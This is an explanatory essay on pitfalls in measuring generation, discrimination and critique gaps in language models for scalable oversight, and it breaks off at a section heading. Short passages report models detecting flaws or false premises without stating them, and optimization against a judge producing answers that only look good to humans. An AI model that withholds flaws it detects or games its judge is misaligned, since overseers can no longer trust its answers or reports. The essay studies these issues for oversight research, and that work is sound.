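# Statistical and design pitfalls in measuring the gaps between generation, discrimination and critique in language models

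## The three abilities and how the gaps between them were first measured

People who train and use large language models need to know which of the models' answers are bad. A person can quickly check a short factual answer, but checking a long summary, a computer program or a proof takes time and expertise, and even a careful reader may miss an error. Researchers in scalable oversight study ways for AI systems to help humans with this checking. Much of their work is about whether a model that can tell an answer is bad can also show a human why, and whether models get better at this as they grow.

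Generation (G) is writing an answer, discrimination (D) is judging whether an answer is flawed, and critique (C) is stating a specific flaw in words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, illustrate the difference between discrimination and critique with a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself and is revealed in the last words of the passage to be "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarize the story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom and its good and active king. A correct discrimination is "yes, this answer has a flaw". A correct critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A model could easily give the summary a high probability of being flawed, because summaries of that kind usually leave something out, without being able to name the omission.

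In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the first systematic way to compare the three abilities within one model. Their paper is better known for another experiment, in which people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. That experiment showed that critiques can be useful, but not how many of the flaws a model can detect appear in its critiques. The team compared G, D and C to try to find out.

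### Three abilities on one axis

The obvious scores for the three abilities have different units: a quality rating for generation, the percentage of correct verdicts for discrimination, and the share of helpful comments for critique. Saunders and colleagues measure all three by answer quality. They use discrimination and critique to choose between answers, then measure how good the chosen answer is.

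1. For G, the model writes one answer to each question. The average quality of these answers is the score.
2. For D, the model writes two answers to the same question and gives each a flaw score. The experimenters keep the answer with the lower flaw score and measure its quality.
3. For C, the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A human rates the critiques, and the experimenters keep the answer whose critique is the less severe.

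Best-of-N means sampling N answers and keeping the one that a judge rates highest, so D and C are both best-of-2 scores with different judges. For the flaw score in step 2, the model reads the question and the answer, then predicts "Yes" or "No" to whether any critique applies. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If one answer gets 0.7 and the other 0.4, D keeps the second.

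In step 3, an unhelpful critique counts as the least severe because it gives no reason to think the answer is bad. Severity matters because a critique can be valid but trivial. In one randomly drawn sample, the model's critique was that "principals" should be "principles", and a labeler (a contractor OpenAI paid to rate such texts) marked it as helpful. A missing fact should count as more severe than a spelling error. The human rating also gives C outside help that D doesn't get, a problem discussed in the next section.

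Each gap is a subtraction, and the order of the letters fixes the sign: the first letter's score comes off the second's.

- GD gap = D − G. A positive value means that the model's own flaw scores pick out better answers than chance would.
- GC gap = C − G. A positive value means that its critiques do so, once a human has rated them.
- CD gap = D − C. A positive value means that the flaw scores pick out better answers than the critiques do.

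Suppose G scores 0.50, C scores 0.54 and D scores 0.58. The GD gap is then 0.08, the GC gap 0.04 and the CD gap 0.04. The GD gap always equals the GC gap plus the CD gap, so only two of the three can vary freely. If the CD gap stays flat as models grow, the other two must change by the same amount.

Saunders and colleagues report three measures of answer quality. Labelers rate each answer on a Likert scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is perfect. A stricter measure, which they call uncritiqueability, is the share of answers without flaws; for tasks with a right answer, this is accuracy. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats a baseline answer, with a tie counting as half. When the baseline is an ordinary sample from the same model, G scores 0.5 at every model size by construction, which makes models of different sizes somewhat easier to compare.

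Win rate also has a known maximum, which Saunders and colleagues put at 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for best-of-2. This follows if the baseline is one of the two sampled answers. A perfect judge then keeps the baseline half the time, which is a tie and counts as half a win, and keeps a better answer the other half, for a total of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the maximum is lower against a fresh, independent sample, at N/(N + 1), or 67% for two samples. Two papers that use different baselines can therefore report different win rates for equally good judges.

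### Pass rate, acceptance rates and ranking accuracy

Later researchers usually call the judging model a verifier, whether it gives a score, a verdict or a written critique. A few standard statistics for verifiers help explain what best-of-2 measures. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the pass rate, p, as the probability that one sampled answer to a question is correct. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Ranking accuracy, A, is the probability that the verifier scores a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, with ties counted as half.

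A small example illustrates all of them. A model writes five answers to one question, and a verifier scores each one for correctness. Three answers are correct and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The verifier accepts answers that score 0.5 or more.

- The pass rate is 3/5, or 0.6.
- The verifier accepts two of the three correct answers, so its true positive rate is 0.67.
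- It rejects one of the two wrong answers, so its true negative rate is 0.5.
- Three correct and two wrong answers form six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in four pairs, ties in one and loses in one, so A = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

With p and A in hand, the accuracy of best-of-2 is easy to work out for answers that are either right or wrong. With probability p² both samples are correct and the verifier cannot go astray. With probability 2p(1 − p) one is correct and one is wrong, and the verifier picks the correct one with probability A. When both are wrong nothing can be done. Hence

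accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A,

and subtracting p leaves the gain over a single sample:

gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

For p = 0.6 and A = 0.75, the accuracy is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, a gain of 12 percentage points. A verifier that never ranked a pair wrongly would reach 0.84. The gain is half as large on the win-rate scale, because for right-or-wrong answers the win rate equals (1 + accuracy of the chosen answer − accuracy of G)/2. D therefore scores 0.56, against 0.50 for G.

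Under this formula, a GD or GC gap can be negative. Because p(1 − p) is never below zero, the gain on a question is negative only if A is below one half, meaning that the judge ranks answers worse than chance. Saunders and colleagues make the same observation about their own definitions, and add that optimizing a generator too hard against its judge can cause this.

### Why best-of-N and not plain accuracy

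It would have been simpler to report how often the discriminator's verdict is right. Saunders and colleagues give two reasons against this. The first is that accuracy depends on how many of the answers are flawed, which changes from model to model. In terms of the statistics above,

accuracy of verdicts = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × true negative rate.

All the discriminators were trained on the same set of labeled summaries, but the answers they judged differed in quality. Labelers found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the answers from the weakest models and in more than 30% of those from the strongest. A useless discriminator that calls every answer flawed would therefore be right more than 85% of the time on the weakest models' answers and less than 70% of the time on the strongest models' answers, so discrimination would appear to get worse with scale. In best-of-2, this discriminator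 would give both answers the same score and choose at random, so it would gain nothing at any size.

Their other reason is that an oversight method needs to tell good from bad answers to the same question. A discriminator can get a respectable accuracy across many questions just by recognizing which questions are hard. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the exact form of this confusion for AUROC, the name under which most papers report ranking accuracy when they pool pairs from all questions:

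pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions),

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. A score that depends on the question alone has exactly 0.5 within questions, because every such pair is a tie, and it can still look excellent when pooled. Bulut rebuilt a published method for predicting success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. Four tokens in, it reached 0.849 when pooled and 0.496 within problems, which is no better than guessing.

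Less extreme effects can also mislead. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a confidence score with a ranking accuracy of 0.583 on pairs from the same question and 0.801 on pairs from different questions. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled accuracy was 0.799, which almost completely hid the weak same-question result. Best-of-N avoids this particular problem because it only compares answers to the same question.

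Best-of-N is also how people use verifiers in practice. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the method is nearly optimal when measured by win rate, which may partly explain why such a simple method is still widely used.

### The tasks and the models

Most of the 2022 results concern topic-based summarization, in which the model summarizes one aspect of a passage. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. Human ratings served as ground truth, so flaws that the labelers missed were not counted. Four synthetic tasks needed no labelers, because a program can check both the answer and the critique. The researchers picked tasks in which a critique is easier to check than the answer, and adjusted details such as the number of digits until the tasks were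 hard but possible for most models.

| Task | What the model must answer | What a critique states | Sign of the CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A summary of one aspect of a passage | Any flaw, in free text | Positive |
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| 3-SAT | True/false values that make a logical formula true | A clause of the formula that comes out false | Positive |
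| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative (according to the appendix) |
| RACE | Two multiple-choice questions about one passage | Which answer is wrong, and the right one | Negative |

The researchers tested five pre-trained models, which differed in their pre-training data among other things. They therefore ranked the models by loss after fine-tuning rather than by number of parameters. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text written by the labelers, and a "larger" model in the plots is one with a lower loss. Each model learned to answer, judge and critique in a single joint training run, so that the roles would not differ in capability. If the answering model can recognize a mistake, the critiquing model should be able to recognize it too.

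All five models learned from the same data for summaries, but for the synthetic tasks each model size had its own training set. The researchers first trained each model to answer, then collected its answers and trained it further to judge and critique answers of that kind. A trend with scale on addition or 3-SAT may therefore be partly due to differences in the data as well as in the models.

### What the study found

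The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. The gain formula predicts this exception, because if p is zero, no judge can find a correct answer to keep. On summaries, both gaps may have grown slightly with scale. Discrimination also stayed ahead of critique on summaries, but the CD gap showed no trend with scale.

On the synthetic tasks, the CD gap was positive for 3-SAT and negative for addition and RACE, and the paper's appendix also lists alphabetizing as negative. The authors suspect that the outside check on critiques produced these negative values. They write that as models get larger, the gap may be decreasing on most synthetic tasks and increasing on RACE, where critiques came close to perfect, but they also describe the trends as inconsistent. When the gap is already negative, a decrease means that discrimination falls further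 below critique. They conclude that gaps depend on the task and that it is not apparent whether the CD gap can close in general.

They also tried larger values of N on summaries. With the discriminator as judge, the gain seemed to increase slightly with model size. With critiques as judge, it did not appear to, and although best-of-4 beat best-of-2, best-of-8 was possibly worse than best-of-4. If both patterns were real, the CD gap would widen with scale at larger N, a less encouraging result than the flat trend at N = 2. They call the critique results noisy, so these results are only weak evidence.

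A model can have a positive CD gap without leaving detected flaws out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might identify a labeler by writing style and predict that this labeler's answers tend to have more flaws. That prediction would improve the flaw score, but no critique would correspond to it. They expect cues like this to make the gap harder to close on realistic tasks than on sums and logical formulas, which lack them.

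### Why the gap matters for oversight

Saunders and colleagues make an argument, which they label highly speculative, about tasks so hard that humans can judge the answers only when someone points out the flaws. A developer would train the model to give answers against which no valid critique turns up. If the model's critiques lag behind its answers (a negative GC gap), it can produce some good answers but often cannot explain what is wrong with the worse ones. Training then does nothing to discourage the worse ones, and further optimization yields answers that look good to humans but are not. C should therefore at least equal G. Closing the CD gap is a more ambitious goal. Whenever the model could tell that an answer was poor, a human would see the reason. If the gap instead widened with scale, humans would see a shrinking share of the flaws their assistant can detect, while the answers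 themselves became harder to fault.

Even if the discriminator is better than the critiques, training on its scores has a drawback, because the discriminator learns from human labels. If nobody knows about a kind of security vulnerability, no label will mark the code that contains it, and the discriminator will learn to let it pass. A critique could still point out the vulnerability, and a programmer could confirm it by inspecting the code. Critique might therefore overtake discrimination on hard tasks, and the authors recommend improving critique as much as possible. Best-of-N scores give an early indication of how well training on a judge's preferences would work, since they show whether those preferences lead to better answers before anyone trains a model on them.

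OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that the CD gap did not appear to decrease for larger models and calls reducing it an important priority. One of the study's authors was less concerned in a later blog post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He found the gap "surprisingly small" and reported that his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of it in toy tasks or on a code dataset built for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size. The two reactions are compatible, because a small gap is reassuring about the models of 2022 but gives no reassurance about their successors if it doesn't shrink as models grow.

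Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering show related behavior. In *RPCBench* (2026), a test with recommendation requests that rest on false premises, seven such models detected the false premise in their reasoning but did not mention it in the final answer in 6,625 of 31,172 responses. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models recover from errors inserted into their reasoning and reach the right answer without mentioning the error. Neither result is a CD gap in the 2022 sense, because Saunders and colleagues always asked their models for a critique. The newer models failed to mention a problem unprompted, which may be much easier to fix.

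Most later work dropped the three-way comparison for a simpler quantity, the generation-verification gap, which is the gain in answer quality when a verifier's judgment filters or reweights a model's answers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that almost no verification method produced a positive gap in the smallest models. With some methods, the gain relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute. This seems encouraging for oversight, but other results are less so. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the ability to verify one's own answers does not naturally improve with scale. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that stronger models gained less from checking their own answers and were more useful as checkers of models from other families. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap on factual questions,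 but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. These studies differ in whose answers the verifier judges, how it delivers its judgment and the scale used to report the gain, and any of these differences could produce or hide a trend.

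## Whether the three scores measure comparable things

The difference between two scores measures a difference in ability only if both tests gave the model the same help and compute, and if a model that knows nothing would score the same on both. Best-of-2 puts G, D and C on the same scale, but it does not make these conditions equal. In C, a human checks the model's critiques. Writing a critique takes more compute than giving a flaw score, and a critique can be right by luck. Each of these differences can change the size of a gap, and some can change its sign.

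### The human check inside C

Suppose a discriminator flags 70% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones, for a net score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The same model then writes a critique of every answer and names a real flaw in 50% of the flawed ones. Its other critiques are all invalid, and a human rejects them. No sound answer loses marks, so the model's net score as a critic is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

For yes/no flags, the net score equals 2A − 1, where A is ranking accuracy. The best-of-2 gain is therefore p(1 − p) times the net score, where p is the share of answers that are correct. If half of all answers are correct, D gains 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 percentage points, over a single sample, and C gains 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 points. The CD gap is then −2.5 points, although the discriminator recognizes 70% of the flawed answers and the critic can explain only 50%.

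The human causes this reversal by removing C's false alarms. D gets no such help, and it is hard to see how it could, because a bare flag gives a human nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that C gets to do "a bit of search against ground truth". A model can offer critiques it has little confidence in without lowering its score when they are wrong.

On some tasks, a critic can earn credit by guessing. In RACE, a critique corrects one of two multiple-choice answers, each with four options, so there are only six possible critiques. A critic that guesses at random gives a valid critique one time in six if exactly one answer is wrong, and one time in three if both are. A discriminator that guesses at random has a net score of zero on average. Guessing helps much less in addition, where a seven-digit sum has 63 possible one-digit corrections, so it can hardly explain the negative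 CD gap there.

To see what the human contributes, let a model check the critiques instead. Call v the share of flawed answers for which the critic names a valid flaw, a the share of valid critiques the checker accepts, and b the share of invalid critiques it accepts. The checker then marks down va + (1 − v)b of the flawed answers and b of the sound ones, so

net score with a model as checker = v(a − b).

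A perfect human checker has a = 1 and b = 0, so the net score equals v. In the example, a checker that accepted 90% of valid critiques and 20% of invalid ones would reduce C's net score from 0.5 to 0.35, which would make the CD gap positive even though the critiques had not changed.

The human check can also create a trend with scale. Its contribution is v[1 − (a − b)], which depends on how well the model writes critiques and how well it could have checked them itself. Suppose two models put everything they can detect into words, so that D equals C when a model is the checker. The small one has v = 0.3 and a − b = 0.4, and the large one has v = 0.6 and a − b = 0.9. With a human as checker, the CD gap rises from −0.18 to −0.06, so discrimination seems to improve relative to critique. Other values would give a falling gap. Saunders and colleagues expect the human's contribution to be small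 for very large models, because learning which critiques humans accept should become easy.

### What happened when a model replaced the human

Saunders and colleagues tried several variants of C on summaries. In some, they replaced the human's rating with the score of a helpfulness model, which predicts whether a labeler would call a critique valid and helpful. They also tried eight critiques per answer instead of one.

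| Variant | Critiques per answer | Who judges them | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | One | Human | Below D |
| C₈ | Eight, from which the helpfulness model picks one | Human | Better than C |
| Cₕ₈ | Eight, all of which the human sees | Human, who goes by the most severe valid critique | Better than C₈, but apparently still below D |
| Cₘ | One | Helpfulness model | About as good as C |
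| Cₘ₈ | Eight, from which the helpfulness model picks one | Helpfulness model | No clear gain over Cₘ |

The results without a human are noisy. The authors report no clear benefit from extra critiques in the text, but an apparent benefit for large models in a figure caption. The helpfulness model is also an imperfect substitute. It learned to predict whether critiques are helpful, not how severe the flaws are, so it may favor trivial complaints.

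A related test gave a similar result. Labelers had written pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and the largest model had to pick the honest one. Picking by the helpfulness score of the best critique became more accurate as the number of critiques grew, but it was never as accurate as picking by the flaw score and seemed to level off below it. On summaries, then, the positive CD gap does not depend on the human check, because C was behind D with human help and stayed behind without it.

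The negative gaps on addition, alphabetizing and RACE are harder to interpret. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the outside check caused them. If so, Cₘ should fall below D, but they did not test this. They had not trained a helpfulness model for the synthetic tasks, where a program replaced the human. Their remark that critiquing RACE answers is easy "relative to knowing when to critique" supports the suspicion, because in C the program determines when a critique applies. Without that test, the negative gaps are weak evidence that models can explain more than they can detect.

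The authors also reply to the objection by arguing that if the human check helps C, this is a real advantage of having a human in the loop. This is a good reply if the question is how useful critiques are for oversight, since a human would read them, but not if the question is whether the model puts into words what it can detect. C with a human measures the first, and Cₘ comes closer to measuring the second, so a study that reports only one of these scores leaves the other question open.

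Some automatic benchmarks replace human judges with a score that ignores the content of the critique. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for counting a critique as good whenever its final verdict on the answer is correct, even if the reasoning is bad. This score measures D, so subtracting it from D would give a small CD gap however poor the critiques were.

### Unequal compute

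The 2022 flaw score requires almost no writing because it is calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In the format Saunders and colleagues used, this verdict comes before the critique, so the discriminator cannot use the critique as written reasoning, whereas a checker that scores the critique can. They give this as one reason C might match or exceed D even in very large models with no human involved, since writing out a flaw may help a model judge the answer. They briefly tried a different order on RACE and found little difference.

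Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple way to count the cost. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

cost = S(1 + λV).

For the 2022 scores, the model writes one answer's worth of text for G and about two for D. If a critique is as long as an answer, C takes four answers' worth with one critique per answer, and 18 with eight. These counts exclude the human's time. With four answers' worth of text, D could choose among four answers instead of two, so a positive CD gap at N = 2 probably understates D's lead at equal compute.

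Singhi and colleagues show that counting the compute used for checking can reverse a comparison between methods. They compared two ways for Llama-3.1-8B to choose answers to competition math problems. In the first, the model writes many solutions and the most common final answer is chosen. In the second, a fine-tuned copy of the model writes checks of each solution, and the solution with the best average verdict is chosen. With 32 checks per solution, the second method needed only a quarter as many solutions to match the first. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so 32 checks could take 64 times as much compute as writing the solution. When the researchers included the checks in the total, the second method needed 8 times as much compute to match the first and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. The pattern held for other model families and for a 70-billion-parameter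 model.

This comparison shows that a gain from verification at a fixed number of answers can disappear when the generator can spend the same compute on more answers. The verifier may still be skilled. A positive GD gap is evidence that a model's judgments contain information, but not that judging is a better use of compute than writing. Saunders and colleagues found something similar when models revised their summaries. Revisions guided by selected critiques did about as well as the best of eight new answers, which took roughly the same compute. Picking the best of several revisions made without critiques seemed to do better.

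*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) applies the same accounting to the choice between verifiers that only give a score and verifiers that write out their reasoning. It counts the compute used for both solutions and checks, and measures the delay on real hardware. The case for the score-only verifier is strongest when the compute budget is small, because the compute it saves can be used to generate more candidate solutions. This is close to an equal-compute comparison of D and C, except that the written reasoning is graded only on its verdict and not on the flaw it identifies.

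### Unequal chance levels, and verdicts against rankings

Guessing almost never produces the right answer to an open question, but it picks the right one of four options 25% of the time and gives the right yes/no verdict 50% of the time if half the candidates are correct. A model that can reliably answer 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 40% when it writes answers, 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% on multiple choice, and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70% on verdicts. Subtracting the raw scores gives a gap of 15 or 30 points, even though the model can answer the same share of questions without guessing in each format.

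The usual correction is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which returns all three scores to 40%. *The Future of Facts* proposes simply subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, a verifier must be right more than 90% of the time to get any credit. Subtraction removes the reward for guessing but leaves the scales unequal. When half the candidates are wrong, the corrected verification score can't exceed 0.5, while generation can reach 1. The model in the example would get 0.2 for verification and 0.4 for generation, a negative gap that is as spurious as the positive one.

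Best-of-2 avoids this problem for D, because a discriminator gains nothing by guessing. But the result depends on whether the discriminator gives a verdict or a score. Suppose it scores every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.7, and accepts anything above 0.5. Its verdicts are worthless because it accepts every answer, but its scores always rank a correct answer above a wrong one.

The gap between D and C in the worked example with the human check changes sign for this reason. The discriminator's 70% and 30% came from verdicts. If those verdicts came from flaw scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between them, the curves' centers are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. Ranking by the scores would then give A = 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the verdicts, and a net score of 0.54, which would put D ahead of C's 0.5. Saunders and colleagues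 used scores for D, while each critique on the synthetic tasks was either valid or invalid. The finer scale favored D there, so it cannot have caused the negative gaps.

*RankAlign* (2025) measures both generation and discrimination on a continuous scale. For many candidate answers to a question, it takes the model's log-odds of producing each candidate and its log-odds of answering "Yes" when asked whether that candidate is correct. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) The correlation between the two measures how well generation and discrimination agree, without requiring a threshold. However, a high correlation does not mean that either ability is good, since a model can assign high log-odds to the same wrong answer in both roles. Nor does a low correlation show which ability is better.

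Studies that use the same name for a gap may subtract different things. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among K samples, minus the share on which the verifier picks a correct one. A large gap by this definition means that the verifier is failing. With two samples, a pass rate of 0.6 and a ranking accuracy of 0.75, this gap and the verifier's gain over a single sample are both 12 points. If ranking accuracy rises to 0.9, the gain grows to 19 points and the gap shrinks to 5. "The gap grows with scale" could therefore be good news in one paper and bad news in another.

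### Two earlier comparisons of writing and judging

Two well-known studies from 2023 and 2024 concluded that models are worse at judging answers than one would expect from how well they write them. The studies used quite different tests, on models that are now several generations old, and are most useful today as examples of study design.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with humans on 13 language datasets, using 500 examples per task for the models. For generation, crowd workers judged whether a free-form answer was correct. For discrimination, the model chose the reference answer from a set of candidates. The hypothesis was that a human who matches the model at generation should be better at discrimination. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat the humans at generation but lost to them at discrimination. Both models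 did so on seven.

This design can show that models have a different balance of abilities from humans, but not that a model judges worse than it writes, because the two percentages measure different things. A generation score of 90% means that workers accepted 90% of the answers, while a discrimination score of 90% means that the model picked the reference answer 90% of the time. The discrimination score depends heavily on the alternatives offered. On XSUM, a news summarization dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off topic and 19% when they contained subtle errors.

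That 19% is below chance for five or fewer candidates, which suggests that something pulled GPT-4 toward the wrong summaries. West and colleagues had GPT-4 write the hard alternatives from altered source text, and the study's crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's writing to human writing. GPT-4 may have had the same preference. If so, the score reflects taste in prose as well as the ability to spot errors.

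For images, the scoring favored generation. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four images per prompt, and West and colleagues scored only the best of the four because users would pick that one. On one dataset the success rate was 85%. If the four images succeeded or failed independently, a single image would have succeeded only about 38% of the time. Different models performed the discrimination task, so the comparison was also not between two abilities of one model.

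The study also found an opposite result. When GPT-4 had to write text under exact constraints, such as a sentence with given words in given positions, it was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, point out that a model may never write the reference answer itself. They had each model write several answers to a question. A random pick from these gave the generation score, and the model's own pick gave the discrimination score. Both scores use the same answers and the same grading, so they have the same minimum and maximum, and a model that picks at random has a difference of zero. This difference is a GD gap as Saunders and colleagues define it, except that the model sees the candidates together instead of scoring each alone. Scoring them separately changed the results little.

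Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models on math problems, trivia, truthful question answering and instruction following. Discrimination was significantly better than generation in only two cases, both on trivia, by 3.2 percentage points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. They concluded that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at writing them. They do not claim that models can never be better at choosing, and a non-significant result does not prove that the gap is zero.

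The mean difference on trivia in Jiang and colleagues' study was −0.99 points, but it was negative only because LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The mean for the other 13 models is +0.23. A model unable to judge would have stayed near 37.1%, so either LLaMA-2 7B favored its wrong answers or the test lowered its score. One scoring rule could have done this. When a model's reply did not name a candidate, they gave it the score of the model's worst answer. They report that such replies were often below 5% and consider the effect unimportant. But with two candidates and a pass rate of 0.6, 5% unusable replies would lower the score by 1.2 points, as much as many of the differences in the study.

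The study also found that stronger models tended to have larger gaps. The strongest ones, including LLaMA-3 70B and GPT-4-turbo, had small positive gaps on nearly every task. If weak models produce more unusable replies, the scoring rule could account for part of this trend. Adding written rationales to the examples in the discrimination prompt barely changed the results for the weaker LLaMA-2 chat models. But discrimination far exceeded generation when the researchers made the wrong trivia answers easier to rule out by replacing them with correct answers to other questions. GPT-4's score on XSUM similarly depended on the alternatives.

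*The Future of Facts* (2026) made the two tests more alike than earlier work had. It taught eight open models 150 invented facts, using only plain sentences that stated each fact, then tested each fact with an open question and a yes/no question. It told the models to reason before answering both, which equalizes the format but not the length of the reasoning. The verification score is the average of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so a model that always says "yes" gets 50%. In every model family, verification rose above chance before generation did, and the fact that yes/no questions are easier to guess cannot explain this order. At some points, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero.

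In the same experiments, the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts. Generation scores collapsed, while verification scores leveled off at a higher floor. Guessing can explain part of this difference, because it scores 50% on the verification test and almost nothing on the generation test. But the floor was also higher for larger models than for smaller ones, and guessing would not produce that difference.

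## Ceiling and floor effects and the choice of scale

Two models can judge answers equally well and still have different gaps. A judge can improve on a model's answers only when some are right and some are wrong. If nearly all are right (a ceiling) or nearly all are wrong (a floor), even a perfect judge gains little. Larger models usually get more questions right, so on any fixed test they move from the floor toward the ceiling, and the gaps change even if judging skill stays the same.

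### Headroom and the best-of-2 gain

For a pass rate p and a ranking accuracy A, the best-of-2 gain is p(1 − p)(2A − 1). The factor p(1 − p) is the headroom, which is the probability that the first answer is wrong and the second is right. A perfect judge improves on the first answer only in that case. The factor 2A − 1 is the share of the headroom that an actual judge achieves, which is one half at A = 0.75.

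The CD gap is the difference between two such gains, so it has the same first factor. It equals 2p(1 − p) times the difference in ranking accuracy between flaw scores and critiques. The last column below assumes ranking accuracies of 0.80 for flaw scores and 0.70 for critiques.

| Pass rate | Headroom (points) | Gain at A = 0.75 (points) | CD gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
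| 0.3 | 21 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Judging skill is the same in every row. Between models with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5, a researcher would find that the gain nearly triples with scale, but between 0.5 and 0.9 it would fall by almost two-thirds. The CD gap would also fall between 0.5 and 0.9, from 5 points to 1.8, even though critiques had not improved relative to flaw scores. Above a pass rate of about 0.85, even a perfect judge gains less than the judge with A = 0.75 gains at 0.5.

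The gain can also rise while judging gets worse. If A drops from 0.75 to 0.65 as the pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the gain increases from 4.5 to 7.5 points.

This matters for the 2022 results on summaries, because the strongest models wrote flawless answers more than twice as often as the weakest. With pass rates of 15% for the weakest and 30% for the strongest, headroom grows from about 13 points to 21. If judging skill had stayed constant, all three gaps would have grown by about two-thirds when measured as the share of flawless answers. So the slight growth that Saunders and colleagues may have seen in the GD and GC gaps isn't evidence of better judging. If the CD gap stayed flat on this measure, the difference in ranking accuracy between critiques and flaw scores would have narrowed. This inference is rough because it treats all questions as equally hard. It also doesn't apply to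 win rates, since a judge can raise its win rate by picking the better of two flawed summaries.

The pass rate at which headroom peaks depends on the number of answers sampled. With N answers and a pass rate of p, a perfect judge gains 1 − p − (1 − p)^N, which is largest at p = 0.5 for N = 2 but at about p = 0.26 for N = 8. A model with a pass rate of 0.5 therefore has more headroom than one with a pass rate of 0.25 at N = 2 (25 points against 19), but less at N = 8 (50 points against 65). Two studies of the same models could report opposite trends only because they sampled different numbers of answers.

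*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for answers that vary continuously in quality. If a verifier's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, its best-of-N gain is ρ times that of a perfect verifier. In the paper's simulation, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain at N = 4,096. Both gains are measured in standard deviations of answer quality, so a model whose answers are all about equally good leaves little to gain on a rating scale too.

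*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* reverses the definition of the gap, measuring how far a verifier falls short of a perfect one. Ceilings and floors affect this measure too. For best-of-2, the shortfall is 2p(1 − p)(1 − A), where p is the pass rate and A is how often the verifier picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. The shortfall shrinks toward zero as the pass rate approaches 100%, even if the verifier doesn't improve.

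### FrontierMath as an example

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, went from near the floor to near the ceiling in little more than a year. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% for the model of that name. Vellum's blog reprints OpenAI's table with the more exact figure of 97.6%, along with 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for its Opus 5. If each model's pass rate were the same on every problem, the best-of-2 headroom would be 19.6 points for Opus 5, 10.7 for Fable 5.1 and 2.3 for GPT-6 Astra.

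A judge with A = 0.75 would thus gain 9.8 points on the answers of Opus 5 and 1.2 on those of GPT-6 Astra. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's headroom is about one problem. A GD gap on this test can no longer measure how well the strongest model judges its answers.

Pass rates vary between problems, which usually lowers the headroom further. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier post by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro with different set-ups. Each run solved six of the 48 problems, and together they solved eight. A perfect judge choosing between the two runs' answers to each problem would have raised the score by two problems, or 4.2 percentage points. The formula predicts a gain of 10.9 points for a uniform pass rate of 12.5%, but the actual gain was smaller because the two runs mostly solved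 the same problems.

### The scaling result in *Mind the Gap*

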